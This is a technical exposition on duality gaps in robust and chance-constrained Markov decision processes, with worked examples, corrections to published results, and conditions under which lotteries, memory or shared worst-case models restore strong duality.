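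A gap of 0.027 is small, about 1.6% of the best permitted reward, and changing ρ barely increases it, with the maximum near ρ = 0.106. Narrowing the range of p to [0.45, 0.55] shrinks the gap at ρ = 0.1 to about 0.003, and the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a point. A longer horizon makes the gap larger. With γ = 0.9 and the original range, the largest gap is about 0.31, or about 4% of the best permitted reward of 7.83, and occurs when V₁ must be at least about 0.85. The example proves that gaps exist, but it doesn't show how large they are in realistic problems.

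The gap appears even in the class of robust problems that is easiest to solve without constraints, so an awkward uncertainty set is not the cause either. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming can find a policy's worst-case value whatever the rewards are. (Dynamic programming here means solving one fixed-point equation that links the values of the states.) The machine's only uncertain transition is the one that follows a₁ in s₀, so its set is (s,a)-rectangular, the more restrictive of the two rectangular kinds. Without the constraint, a problem with a compact set of this kind always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, which here is "always a₀".

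### A correction to the published number

Ma and colleagues present the machine as the first explicit example of a robust constrained MDP with a duality gap, and their general formulas agree with the calculation above. But their numerical example, which keeps the same range of p and the same γ but sets ρ = 1, reports a gap of 21/22. This is not a valid gap, because no policy can meet the requirement when the largest achievable worst-case V₁ is 2/9, the value for "always a₁". Their formula for the necessary probability of a₁ also gives 8, and a probability can't exceed 1.

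The figure comes from using the formulas outside the range where they apply. At ρ = 1, they give a primal value of 1/2 and a dual value of −5/11, a difference of 21/22. Neither number is a value of the problem at ρ = 1, so the difference does not contradict weak duality, which rules out a primal value above the dual value. Every policy has a negative margin there, so no permitted policy exists whose reward could be the primal value, and D(λ) falls without limit as λ grows.

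The theorem still holds after the correction. For every ρ strictly between 0 and 2/9, some policy strictly satisfies the requirement, and the dual value is strictly greater than the primal value. The two formulas cross at ρ = 2/9, which is why the printed difference has the wrong sign. Under the sign convention of Ma and colleagues, the gap at ρ = 0.1 is −3/110, so "strictly positive" in their theorem should refer to the dual value minus the primal value.

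### The worst model need not change with the policy

The gap is usually explained instead through the robust visitation distribution, which is the occupancy measure of a policy under that policy's own worst model. The worst model may change when the policy changes, so the average of two robust visitation distributions may not be the robust visitation distribution of any policy. Wang and colleagues at first expected the robust problem to have no gap, like the ordinary constrained problem. They then proved that some robust MDPs have a non-convex set of robust visitation distributions.

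The example has three states. In state 1, where every episode starts, action a earns nothing and leads to state 2, while action b earns 2 and leads to state 3. From states 2 and 3 the controller earns 1 and returns to state 1. The uncertainty is a contamination. With probability 1 − δ the next state follows the known model, and with probability δ it may be any state. In the worst model, it is then the state with the lowest value. If the policy picks a more than half the time, its average reward in state 1 is below 1 and state 1 has the lowest value. If it picks a less than half the time, states 2 and 3 tie for the lowest.

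Take γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2. Solving the flow equations shows that every policy that favours a spends 71.4% of its discounted time in state 1, and every policy that favours b spends 64.3% there. An equal average of "always a" and "always b" has 67.9% in state 1, with a chosen on 52.6% of those visits. But a policy that chooses a on 52.6% of visits favours a, so it spends 71.4% of its time in state 1. No stationary policy has the average distribution. (The distributions in the appendix of Wang and colleagues leave out the contamination, but the lemma holds with it included.)

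The lemma rules out the standard proof of strong duality, which needs the average of any two achievable distributions to be achievable. It does not establish a duality gap, because the example has no constraint and convexity is sufficient but not necessary for strong duality. The gap depends only on the best reward at each constraint level, and this reward can be a concave function of the level even when the set of achievable distributions is not convex.

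An example in Grand-Clément's notes shows this, although he uses it for another purpose. It has two models with γ = ½. In the first, action a₁ brings a return of 1 and leaves no further choices, while a₂ wastes a step. In the second, a₂ brings a return of 4 and leaves no further choices, while a₁ wastes a step. A stationary policy that picks a₁ with probability x has returns R₁ = 2x/(1 + x) and R₂ = 8(1 − x)/(2 − x) in the two models. The possible pairs (R₁, R₂) form a curve, which is not a convex set, but R₂ = 16(1 − R₁)/(4 − 3R₁) is a concave function of R₁. If the designer maximises R₂ subject to R₁ ≥ ½, the best stationary return and the dual value over stationary policies are both 3.2.

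The two-state machine is the reverse case, because its robust visitation distributions form convex sets but it has a gap. For every policy that ever plays a₁, the worst model for the reward has p = 0.25 and the worst model for the constraint has p = 0.75. For the policy that always plays a₀, p makes no difference. The robust visitation distributions for the reward are therefore the occupancy measures of the model with p = 0.25, and those for the constraint are the occupancy measures of the model with p = 0.75. Each set is convex by the argument for ordinary constrained MDPs.

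Averaging fails because no stationary policy is halfway between "always a₀" and "always a₁" in both models. In the reward's model, the policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of the two policies plays a₁ on 8/19 of its visits to s₀. In the constraint's model, the halfway policy plays a₁ on 8/17 of them, about 47%. With 8/19, the worst-case reward is exactly halfway, at 19/11, but the worst-case V₁ is 0.100 instead of 0.111. With 8/17, V₁ is exactly halfway, but the reward drops to 1.70.

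In Ma and colleagues' machine counterexample, averages of visitation distributions do belong to policies when the reward or the constraint is considered alone, so the usual explanation does not give the cause of this gap. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) cites Wang and colleagues for the non-convex set and gives it as the reason strong duality is not guaranteed. Ma and colleagues credit Ghosh with a similar argument, that these averages need not belong to any policy, and present their counterexample as its justification.

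*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) comes closer to explaining the gap. It lists two obstacles to solving robust constrained MDPs. The first is the lack of strong duality, which rules out primal-dual methods. The second is that the reward and the constraint may have different worst models, which rules out robust value iteration (the standard dynamic programming method) on their weighted sum. The paper doesn't connect the two obstacles, but the machine example shows that the second can cause the first.

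Two fixed models are enough to open the gap. If we discard the uncertainty set and evaluate the reward at p = 0.25 and the constraint at p = 0.75, every number in the table stays the same. Grand-Clément proves that when several objectives share one transition model, the combinations of returns that stationary policies can achieve form a convex set, but when the models differ, they may not. A worst-case model that changes with the policy could add other difficulties.

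Using different models for the reward and the constraint does not always produce a gap. If the machine's two models were swapped, with the reward scored at p = 0.75 and the constraint at p = 0.25, k would be 1/3, and the same formula would give a concave curve with no gap. This is the optimistic version of the problem, in which each total gets its best model. In this machine, the curve sags because both totals are scored under their worst models.

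A robust constraint does not always create a gap. If one model is the worst for both the reward and the constraint under every policy, the robust problem is an ordinary constrained MDP in that model, and strong duality holds. This might be the case for a drone if the only uncertainty is the strength of a headwind, which both slows it down and drains its battery. A gap can arise when the same model error would hurt the reward and help the constraint, or vice versa, as an error in the success rate of maintenance requests does.

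## What restores strong duality for worst-case constraints?

The two-state machine has a gap because no stationary policy lies halfway between "always a₀" and "always a₁" in both of the models that determine its score. One remedy is to give the controller more policies to choose from, which removes the gap for any uncertainty set but changes what the guarantee means. The other is to consider only problems where the uncertainty doesn't put the reward in conflict with the constraint, since stationary policies are enough for those.

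### Lotteries over policies

Let the machine draw a policy at the start of every episode: "always a₁" with probability 0.45 and "always a₀" otherwise. In their worst cases these policies have V₁ = 2/9 and V₁ = 0, so the lottery guarantees 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, exactly the requirement. Its worst-case reward is

0.45 × 16/11 + 0.55 × 2 = 193/110 ≈ 1.755,

which equals the dual value. The best permitted stationary policy earns 190/110.

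To see why this works in general, imagine an adversary who picks the model from U so as to do the most harm. Against a lottery that plays π₁ with probability α and π₂ otherwise, each model P yields an expected reward that is linear in α. The worst case is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave in α:

min over P of [α R(π₁, P) + (1 − α) R(π₂, P)] ≥ α min over P of R(π₁, P) + (1 − α) min over P of R(π₂, P).

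A lottery between two policies has a worst-case reward at least as high as the average of their worst-case rewards, because the adversary must choose one model for both policies instead of a different one for each. The same is true of the constraint margin. The perturbation function is therefore concave, so Slater's condition gives strong duality, even if the uncertainty set is not rectangular.

### Before the draw or after it

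The two sides of the inequality differ in whether the adversary chooses the model before or after the policy is drawn. The left side applies if the model is a fixed fact about the world, such as how often a worn part fails, because it can't depend on the draw. If an opponent sees which policy is running and responds, the right side applies. Zhang and colleagues use the right side to define a mixed policy's value.

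Strong duality holds whether the adversary chooses the model before or after a policy is drawn from the lottery, but the optimal values can differ. If the adversary chooses after the draw, a lottery's Lagrangian value is the average of its policies' values, so it never exceeds the best of them. Allowing lotteries therefore leaves the dual value unchanged and raises the primal value to match it, so the original duality gap equals the reward that lotteries add. If the adversary chooses before the draw, a lottery can also hedge against the choice of model, and both the primal and dual values may rise.

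In the machine the timing makes no difference, because p = 0.25 is the worst model for the reward of either policy and p = 0.75 is the worst for V₁. A small example shows that it can matter a lot. From the start state, where it has nothing to choose, the controller moves to state x with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, and otherwise to state y. In y it collects ½ of reward and ½ of a required utility. In x it chooses between action A, which brings a reward of 1 and no utility, and action B, which brings a utility of 1 and no reward. The episode then ends. (Discounting would scale every number equally, so the table omits it.)

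| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| A in x | ½ | 0 |
| B in x | 0 | ½ |
| Coin toss on reaching x | ½ | ½ |
| Even lottery at the start, model chosen before the draw | ½ | ½ |
| Even lottery at the start, model chosen after the draw | ¼ | ¼ |

Suppose the utility must be at least 0.4. If the adversary moves after the draw, the lottery has to pick B with probability 0.8, and it guarantees a reward of only 0.1. The stationary policy that tosses a coin in x guarantees 0.5. Zhang and colleagues allow only lotteries over deterministic policies, which excludes the coin toss. Their class has no duality gap in this example, but its best policy is much worse than the coin toss. If the lottery can also include randomised stationary policies, this loss disappears and the proof of strong duality still holds.

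### Memory can replace the lottery

A controller that remembers its own actions doesn't need a lottery at the start. Grand-Clément gives the construction, which is the variant of Kuhn's theorem mentioned earlier. After a history h, the controller picks action a with probability

π(a | h) = [α w₁(h) π₁(a | h) + (1 − α) w₂(h) π₂(a | h)] / [α w₁(h) + (1 − α) w₂(h)],

where w₁(h) is the product of the probabilities that π₁ gives to the actions already taken in h, and w₂(h) is the same product for π₂. In effect, the controller works out from its past actions how likely it is that the lottery would have drawn each policy.

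The transition probabilities cancel out of this formula because they are the same whichever policy is running, so one rule reproduces the lottery in every model. Stationary policies can't do this. The machine's halfway policy, for example, was different in each model. So history-dependent randomised policies have no duality gap under Slater's condition, whatever the uncertainty set. The cancellation works even if the adversary can change the model during the episode in response to what has happened so far.

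The rule for the machine is to play a₁ with probability 0.45 on the first step, then repeat whichever action it played first forever, which requires one bit of memory.

Using memory can also improve on this lottery. One policy requests maintenance until a request succeeds and then never asks again. Its worst-case V₁ is 0.2 and its worst-case reward is 11/7 ≈ 1.571. An even lottery between this policy and "always a₀" meets the requirement of 0.1 exactly and guarantees a reward of 25/14 ≈ 1.786. Requests succeed three times as often in the worst-case model for the reward as in the worst-case model for the constraint, so stopping after a success reduces the loss of reward by more than it reduces the gain in V₁.

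The figure of 1.786 is higher than the earlier dual value of 1.755 because that dual value bounds only stationary policies and lotteries over them. The larger class of history-dependent policies has a higher dual value. A policy with memory may therefore exceed a bound computed for stationary policies.

The problem can still be hard to solve after the duality gap is closed. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the plain average of a policy's returns in two different models is already NP-hard, even over history-dependent policies. The robust Lagrangian has the same structure because it adds a reward from one model to a utility from another.

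### A game between a policy and a multiplier

Zhang and colleagues base their algorithm for robust constrained MDPs with an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set on lotteries over policies. Their Proposition 3.1 states that strong duality holds under Slater's condition if we replace the set of deterministic policies with its convex hull, which they take to be the set of all lotteries over finitely many deterministic policies. The proof relies on their definition of a lottery's value, which makes the reward and every margin linear in the lottery's probabilities.

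The Lagrangian is then linear in the lottery and in λ, so a repeated game between two players can solve the problem. In each round:

1. The policy player finds a deterministic policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the current λ.
2. The multiplier player updates λ with a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed λ in hindsight.
3. The algorithm averages the multipliers so far and forms an even lottery over the policies so far. It compares the highest Lagrangian value that any policy reaches at the average λ with the lowest value that any λ gives the lottery.

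The optimum is at most the first of these values and at least the second. When they differ by less than a tolerance ω, the algorithm stops and returns the lottery. Common no-regret methods need on the order of 1/ω² rounds. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds an exact maximiser in step 1 and evaluates both values exactly.

Zhang and colleagues require the utility V_g to be at least τ but mistakenly subtract λ(V_g − τ) from the reward, which would reward violations. Their pseudocode has the same sign, so anyone implementing it for a lower bound on utility should reverse the sign. The account above uses the correct sign, and the error doesn't affect the strong duality result.

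### Why greedy improvement fails

Step 1 is the hard part. Most reinforcement learning algorithms solve this kind of problem greedily, estimating the value of each next state and then choosing the action that looks best in each state. This works for robust MDPs without constraints and for constrained MDPs with a known model, but it can fail for MDPs that are both robust and constrained.

The example with states x and y shows how a greedy method can choose the wrong action. At λ = 1, the score is the sum of reward and utility. In x, action A, action B and the coin toss between them all score 1, so the greedy method treats them as equal. From the start state, however, the coin toss scores 1 and A scores only ½, because the worst model for the reward leads to y and the worst model for the utility leads to x. If A's reward rises from 1 to 1.1, the greedy method must choose A in x, although A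 still gives only half the coin toss's value from the start. The method fails because it stores a single number for x, without recording how much of it is reward and how much is utility, and the two worst cases depend on that split.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. They consider update rules that take estimated state values and return improved ones, and they show that no such rule can have both of the following properties for every multiplier:

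- In each state, the update is linear in the policy's action probabilities there, which is what makes a greedy choice optimal.
- For every policy, repeated updates converge to that policy's Lagrangian value, with the largest error shrinking by a factor of at least γ each time.

Their printed counterexample relies on the wrong sign. With the correct sign, its two policies satisfy the inequality that these properties imply, for every λ ≥ 0. The theorem is still true, and the x–y example proves it. The policies "A in x" and "coin toss in x" act alike in the start state, so the two properties together would force their values there to differ by at most γ times their largest difference in any state. But their values agree in x and y, so their largest difference is the one in the start state. That difference is positive, so it can't be at most γ times itself when γ < 1.

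The theorem rules out only one family of algorithms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger state, or extra structure in the uncertainty set, might avoid this limitation.

### Contamination with a fail state

They find such structure in R-contamination, the kind of uncertainty in the three-state example of Wang and colleagues. With P° for the known nominal model and β for the probability that the adversary chooses the next state, the worst-case value of a deterministic policy satisfies

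V(s) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − β) Σ P°(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γβ min V,

where a is the policy's action in s, the sum runs over next states s′, and min V is the lowest value of any state.

The last term, which caused the problem in the three-state example, usually depends on the policy. Zhang and colleagues remove it by assuming a fail state, which the controller can never leave and where it earns no reward or utility. If rewards and utilities are nonnegative elsewhere, the fail state has the lowest value, zero, under every policy. The term then vanishes, leaving the ordinary equation for the nominal model with discount factor γ(1 − β). The designer can therefore train in one known model with a shorter horizon, and greedy methods work again.

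In this case, strong duality holds without the lottery. Both worst cases send the controller to the fail state, so the robust problem is an ordinary constrained MDP and there is no duality gap over stationary randomised policies. The thresholds and the tests still use the original γ.

The assumption fits tasks in which a failure ends all progress and also counts against every constraint. It doesn't fit a limit on total damage if a failure stops the damage from accumulating, because the fail state would then be the best state for that constraint and the two worst-case models would differ. For the assumption to hold, the designer would have to count a failure as causing the maximum damage at every later step.

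Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car-racing task in which the agent receives 96 × 96 colour images of the track and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. Each of the 281 track tiles adds about 3.6 points to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.1. The two constraints are designed to work against speed. They require discounted braking of at least 2 and discounted distance from the lane's centre of at least 4. The baseline used γ = 0.95 with no robustness. The robust versions trained at γ = 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to β of about 2.6% and 5.3%. Lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.90 shortens the effective horizon from 20 steps to 10.

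After 25 rounds, each version had a measured duality gap below 0.01. The researchers then changed the engine power, inertia, brake strength or steering angle, and scored each lottery at the original γ = 0.95. The versions with shorter horizons met the constraints under more of these changes, and also earned more reward under some steering changes.

This is modest evidence, from one task and three random seeds. The researchers also set the thresholds close to the baseline's results, so that it met the braking constraint and missed the other. Some of the baseline's failures are therefore weak evidence about robustness. The penalty per step also breaks the assumption of nonnegative rewards, since a car that stands still does slightly worse than one in the fail state. The scores are averages over 25 policies, so they don't show how many of those policies would meet the constraints on their own.

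### Does the lottery solve the original problem?

Ma and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues do not restore strong duality for the policies in the classical results, which randomise within each state. They argue that Zhang and colleagues obtain strong duality by redefining the set of policies.

The theorem of Paternain and colleagues gives the same optimum with or without lotteries over policies, so it doesn't settle whether to allow them in the robust problem, where the optimum can change. The modeler has to decide whether the application permits them. If the controller may remember its first action, the lottery in the machine example is also an ordinary history-dependent policy.

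The practical objection is stronger. In 55% of draws, the lottery selects "always a₀", a policy that never requests maintenance and violates the constraint in every model. The guarantee of 0.1 is an average over draws, and no policy in the lottery gives exactly 0.1.

How much this matters depends on how often the user redraws. An expected-value constraint guarantees little about a single episode anyway. In the worst model for maintenance (p = 0.75), a run reaches a discounted total of 0.1 only if one of its first three steps leads to s₁. This happens in about 28% of runs under the best stationary policy and about 26% under the lottery, so someone who watches single episodes would hardly notice a difference.

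The difference appears when an operator keeps the result of a draw. With one draw for each of 100 machines, about 55 machines never get any maintenance, while the stationary policy treats all 100 alike. A guarantee averaged over draws is reasonable when only the total of the constrained quantity over many episodes matters, as with a yearly energy budget or a contract that promises a workshop a minimum amount of work. The operator can then replace the random draw with a fixed schedule that uses "always a₁" in nine of every twenty episodes. The guarantee is poor when each draw affects a different patient or passenger, or when the operator deploys the drawn policy only once.

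### Known transitions and uncertain rewards

Some robust problems have no gap even for stationary policies. The simplest case is a designer who knows how the system moves but not exactly what each step earns or costs. Each policy then has a single occupancy measure μ, whatever the true rewards are. For a set 𝓡 of possible rewards and a set 𝓒 of possible costs, the problem is:

maximise the minimum over r in 𝓡 of Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)
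subject to the maximum over c in 𝓒 of Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d, the flow equations, and μ ≥ 0.

A minimum of linear functions is concave and a maximum of them is convex, so this is a concave program over a convex set. Strong duality therefore holds under Slater's condition, even if the reward and the cost have different worst cases. Neither 𝓡 nor 𝓒 has to be rectangular. For the unconstrained problem, Grand-Clément shows that a finite list of reward scenarios leads to a linear program with one inequality per scenario. With finite lists for both rewards and costs, the constrained problem is also a linear program, so strong duality doesn't require Slater's condition.

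The two-state machine illustrates this when p is fixed at 0.5, so that V₀ = 2 − V₁, and the rewards are uncertain. In one scenario, a step in s₀ earns 1 and a step in s₁ earns 0. In the other, they earn 0.9 and 0.5. The guaranteed reward is therefore the smaller of 2 − V₁ and 1.8 − 0.4V₁. It falls by 0.4 per unit of V₁ until V₁ reaches ⅓, and by 1 per unit after that, so it is concave in V₁, as strong duality requires. If V₁ must be at least 0.1, the primal and dual values are both 1.76.

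*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that problems with uncertain costs and fixed transitions are equivalent to convex MDPs, which minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure. The proof expresses the convex function as a maximum of linear functions and treats each one as a possible cost. The class therefore includes imitation learning and pure exploration, which are both convex MDPs.

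The result assumes that the controller can't see the rewards it collects. In an example by Grand-Clément, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the controller doesn't know which is which. The best stationary policy chooses between them with equal probability at each step and guarantees ½/(1 − γ), or 5 at γ = 0.9. A controller that sees its first reward knows the better action from then on and guarantees ½ + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5 at the same γ. The stationary problem still has no duality gap, but its dual value isn't an upper bound on what a controller that sees its rewards can guarantee.

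According to *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025), earlier work on robust constrained MDPs mostly dealt with uncertain running costs. The paper's reformulation for uncertain transitions contains bilinear constraints, which multiply unknowns together. Such constraints need not define a convex set, so the argument above doesn't apply here.

### One model that is worst for everything

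The drone problem with an uncertain headwind had no duality gap because one model was worst for both the reward and the constraint under every policy. This condition is hard to meet because it must hold even for absurd policies. For example, a strong headwind might help a drone that flies in the wrong direction.

It turns out that the condition needs to hold for only one policy. Pick any model P* in U and let π* be the best permitted policy in it. For every policy, the robust reward is at most the reward in P*, and the robust margin is at most the margin in P*. The robust Lagrangian is therefore never above the Lagrangian for P*, and so

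robust dual value ≤ dual value in P* = primal value in P* = R(π*, P*).

Suppose P* is the worst model for both the reward and the cost of π*. Then π* also meets the robust constraint, and its robust reward is R(π*, P*). The robust primal value is therefore at least as high as the robust dual value, so there is no duality gap.

This gives the designer a practical test, which is to guess the worst model, solve the ordinary constrained problem in it, and compute the worst-case reward and cost of the resulting policy over U. If both worst cases occur in the guessed model, the policy is optimal for the robust problem and there is no duality gap. For rectangular sets, computing the worst-case reward and cost is an ordinary robust evaluation.

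When the test fails, the same inequality still shows that the gap is at most the best permitted reward in any one model of U minus the worst-case reward of any policy that meets the robust constraint. For the machine at ρ = 0.1, the best permitted reward is 1.9 in every model and the best robust policy earns 1.727, so the bound is 0.173, while the true gap is 0.027.

### Small uncertainty sets

The duality gap should be close to zero when the model is nearly certain, and the same inequality gives a bound of this kind. Let c be the largest total variation distance, over all state-action pairs, between the transition probabilities of a central model P₀ and those of any other model in U. (Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event.) The distance c is at most the diameter of U, which is the largest such distance between any two of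 its models. Suppose rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1.

The value of what follows a transition lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so changing the probabilities of one transition by c changes the expected value by at most c/(1 − γ). Adding this up over all steps with discounting gives, for every policy, a change in total reward or total cost of at most

ε = γc / (1 − γ)².

A policy with a margin of at least ε in P₀ therefore meets the robust constraint, and its worst-case reward is at most ε below its reward in P₀. If v₀ is the perturbation function in P₀, the robust primal value is at least v₀(ε) − ε, while the robust dual value is at most v₀(0). Hence

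gap ≤ v₀(0) − v₀(ε) + ε.

Because P₀ is a single known model, v₀ is concave. If some policy π̄ has a margin ξ in P₀, with ξ ≥ ε, then v₀ falls between 0 and ε by at most ε/ξ times the difference between v₀(0) and the reward of π̄. This gives

gap ≤ ε [1 + (v₀(0) − R(π̄, P₀)) / ξ].

The same fraction bounded the Lagrange multiplier when the model was known. For a fixed P₀ and π̄, the bound is proportional to c, so it shrinks at least in proportion to the diameter. When the constraint has little slack, ξ is small and even slight uncertainty can make the bound large.

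At ρ = 0.1, narrowing the range of p from [0.45, 0.55] to [0.495, 0.505] reduces the machine's gap from about 0.0034 to 0.0003. The bound falls from 0.2 to 0.02, which is the right proportion, but it is around 60 times larger than the gap. The bound doesn't apply to the full range [0.25, 0.75], because ε is 0.5 and the largest margin in P₀ is only 0.3.

Ma and colleagues also use the diameter in an error bound for their proposed algorithm. That bound limits how far the algorithm's output can be from the best robust policy, which is a different quantity from the duality gap.

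The derivation also suggests that, when U is small, one can avoid robust optimisation by solving the ordinary constrained problem in P₀ with the limit tightened by ε. The resulting policy meets the constraint in every model of U, and its worst-case reward falls short of the robust optimum by no more than the bound above. This method quickly becomes less useful as the horizon lengthens, because ε grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.001 already makes ε about 10, while no total can exceed 100.

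## When does a probability constraint open a gap, and when does extra memory close it?

In the robust problems, the gap came from evaluating the reward and the constraint under different models. A limit on the probability that something goes wrong during an episode can open a gap even in one known model. The limit applies to the whole episode, but a policy without memory chooses actions from the current state alone, so it can't account for whether something has already gone wrong.

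### Two steps and one limit

Suppose an episode has two steps and no discounting. At each step the controller picks either a risky action, which earns 1, or a safe action, which earns 0. The probability that it picks the risky action at least once must be at most 0.36. This is a chance constraint on the trajectory's total cost, where each risky action has cost 1, the cost limit d is 0 and the tolerated failure probability δ is 0.36.

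A policy without memory picks the risky action with probability q₁ at the first step and, independently, q₂ at the second. It avoids the risky action at both steps with probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), which must be at least 0.64. Its expected reward, q₁ + q₂, is largest when the factors 1 − q₁ and 1 − q₂ have the smallest sum. For a given product, the sum is smallest when the factors are equal, so the best choice is 0.8 for both. The policy then takes the risky action with probability 0.2 at each step and earns 0.4 in expectation.

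The Lagrangian is

L = q₁ + q₂ + λ[(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) − 0.64].

The Lagrangian is linear in each of q₁ and q₂ when the other is fixed, so some deterministic policy always attains the maximum. Its value is 0.36λ for "always safe" and 2 − 0.64λ for "always risky". Taking the risky action exactly once gives 1 less than "always risky", so it is never optimal. The larger of the first two values is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 0.72, so the dual value is 0.72 and the gap is 0.32.

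| Policy | Reward | Probability of any risky action | Lagrangian at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| risky with probability 0.2 at each step | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| risky with probability 0.5 at each step | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| always risky | 2.00 | 1 | 0.72 |
| risky first with probability 0.36, then repeat | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The last policy in the table needs memory, and it earns the full dual value.

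For a general tolerance δ, the best memoryless policy earns 2(1 − √(1 − δ)). This is convex in δ, but strong duality would require it to be concave. The dual value is 2δ, about twice what the memoryless policy earns when δ is small. The gap is much larger in longer episodes. With N steps, the memoryless policy earns N(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)) and the dual value is Nδ. At δ = 0.36 and ten steps, these are about 0.44 and 3.6.

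### Which distribution the probability depends on

The probability of an event is the expectation of its indicator, a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ, then the probability of breaking the limit is the sum of p(τ) over the trajectories that break it, which is linear in p.

The probability of breaking the limit is not linear in the occupancy measure. The occupancy measure doesn't even determine it, because it doesn't record which actions occur together in an episode. For example, the last policy in the table takes the risky action with probability 0.36 at each of the two steps. A policy that chooses independently at each step with the same probability has the same occupancy measure and earns the same 0.72. But the independent policy breaks the limit in 59% of episodes (1 − 0.64²), while the repeating policy does so in only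 36%, because its risky actions fall in the same episodes.

Whether there is a duality gap therefore depends on which trajectory distributions the allowed policies can produce. As in the robust problems, history-dependent policies can reproduce any lottery, so under Slater's condition there is no gap, whatever event the constraint concerns. The two-step example shows that policies without memory produce a nonconvex set of trajectory distributions.

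### A flag in the state

Remembering the entire history would be impractical, but the example needs only one bit. Let a flag start at 1 and drop to 0 when the controller first picks the risky action, and let the policy see it. The policy now consists of three probabilities of picking the risky action: q at the first step, r₁ at the second step if the flag is still 1, and r₀ at the second step if it is 0. The probability v of breaking the limit and the expected reward are

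v = q + (1 − q) r₁,
reward = v + q r₀.

Since q is at most v and r₀ is at most 1, the reward is at most 2v, which is 0.72 when v is at its limit of 0.36. Setting q = 0.36, r₁ = 0 and r₀ = 1 achieves this reward. The flag raises the primal value from 0.40 to 0.72 and doesn't change the dual value, so the gap closes.

The flag works because it turns the probability into an expected cost. The controller incurs a cost of 1 when the flag drops, which happens at most once per episode, so the expected total of this cost equals the probability of breaking the limit. The enlarged problem, whose states pair an original state with the flag, is then an ordinary expected-cost constrained MDP, so the controller needs no memory beyond the flag.

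It also has the ties found in such problems. At λ = 2, every value of q gives a Lagrangian of 0.72 as long as r₁ = 0 and r₀ = 1, so the right multiplier doesn't determine how often the controller should take the risk.

Other trajectory constraints need other summaries of the past:

- **Staying in a safe set.** Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint, because it bounds the probability that all steps are safe together. One flag is enough.
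- **Reaching a target while avoiding obstacles.** The flag needs three values, for episodes that have failed, are still under way or have arrived. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) covers this case and proves that a finite multiplier and a mixed policy attain the dual value.
- **Keeping a total cost within a limit.** The state needs the remaining budget B. It starts at B₀ = d and follows Bₜ₊₁ = (Bₜ − cₜ)/γ, where cₜ is the cost at step t. Division by γ expresses the budget in the money of the current step. If costs are never negative, the episode stays within its limit exactly when B never falls below zero, so the charge of 1 falls due the first time it does.

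Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) developed the theory of the safe-set flag in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, for a finite number of steps and possibly continuous states and actions. They assume that the action set is compact and that costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. They also assume that there is a smallest finite multiplier that yields a safe enough policy. Strong duality then holds over mixed policies, which are equivalent here to history-dependent ones.

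The proof represents each deterministic policy as a point in a plane whose axes are expected cost and probability of safety. Randomizing among these policies gives the convex hull of the points. The relevant edge of the hull is a curve, so any point on it lies on a line segment between two of the original points. An optimal controller therefore never has to mix more than two deterministic policies.

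The algorithm solves the enlarged MDP for a trial value of λ, checks whether the resulting policy is safe enough, and halves the interval that contains the best multiplier. Finally, it mixes the policies from the two ends of the interval so that the probability of safety is exactly the required one. After M halvings, the expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most a quarter of the initial interval's width divided by 2ᴹ. The two-step example needs no halvings, because mixing the policies from the two ends of the initial interval, "always risky" and "always safe", with weights 0.36 and 0.64 is already optimal.

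### Deterministic policies can reopen the gap

Engineers often want a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation. In the two-step example, such a policy breaks the limit with probability 0 or 1, even with the flag, so the only permitted one is "always safe", which earns no reward. The dual value remains 0.72, because deterministic policies already attain the maximum of the Lagrangian. The gap is therefore 0.72, more than twice the gap for randomised policies without memory.

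Space missions state their requirements as probabilities. Before the two Mars Exploration Rovers entered the atmosphere, for example, operators checked that the probability of a safe landing was at least 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) look for a table that assigns one control to each state at each step, which the spacecraft can store and look up. A joint chance constraint can't be written as a sum over steps, so they replace it with a stricter constraint on the expected number of violations. This makes the problem an expected-cost constrained MDP, but the restriction to deterministic tables can still leave a gap.

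They search for the multiplier at which the risk of the policy that maximises the Lagrangian crosses the limit. They warn that the dual function often has kinks, where its slope jumps. At a kink, the risk jumps from one side of the limit to the other, and there may be no deterministic maximiser whose risk equals the limit. In the two-step example, the kink is at λ = 2, where the probability of breaking the limit jumps from 1 to 0.

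An identity that Ono and colleagues use also bounds the lost reward. If a policy π maximises the Lagrangian at λ, then f(π) = D(λ) − λg(π). If π also meets the constraint, its reward falls short of the dual value by at most λg(π), the multiplier times the unused part of the tolerance. For "always safe" this is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the bound is exact there. The loss may be small in a large, noisy problem, because a small change in λ tends to switch the action in a few rarely visited states. The risk then moves in small steps, and one of them will land near the limit. Ono and colleagues simulated Mars landings with four million states per step, and their search typically took 10 to 30 iterations.

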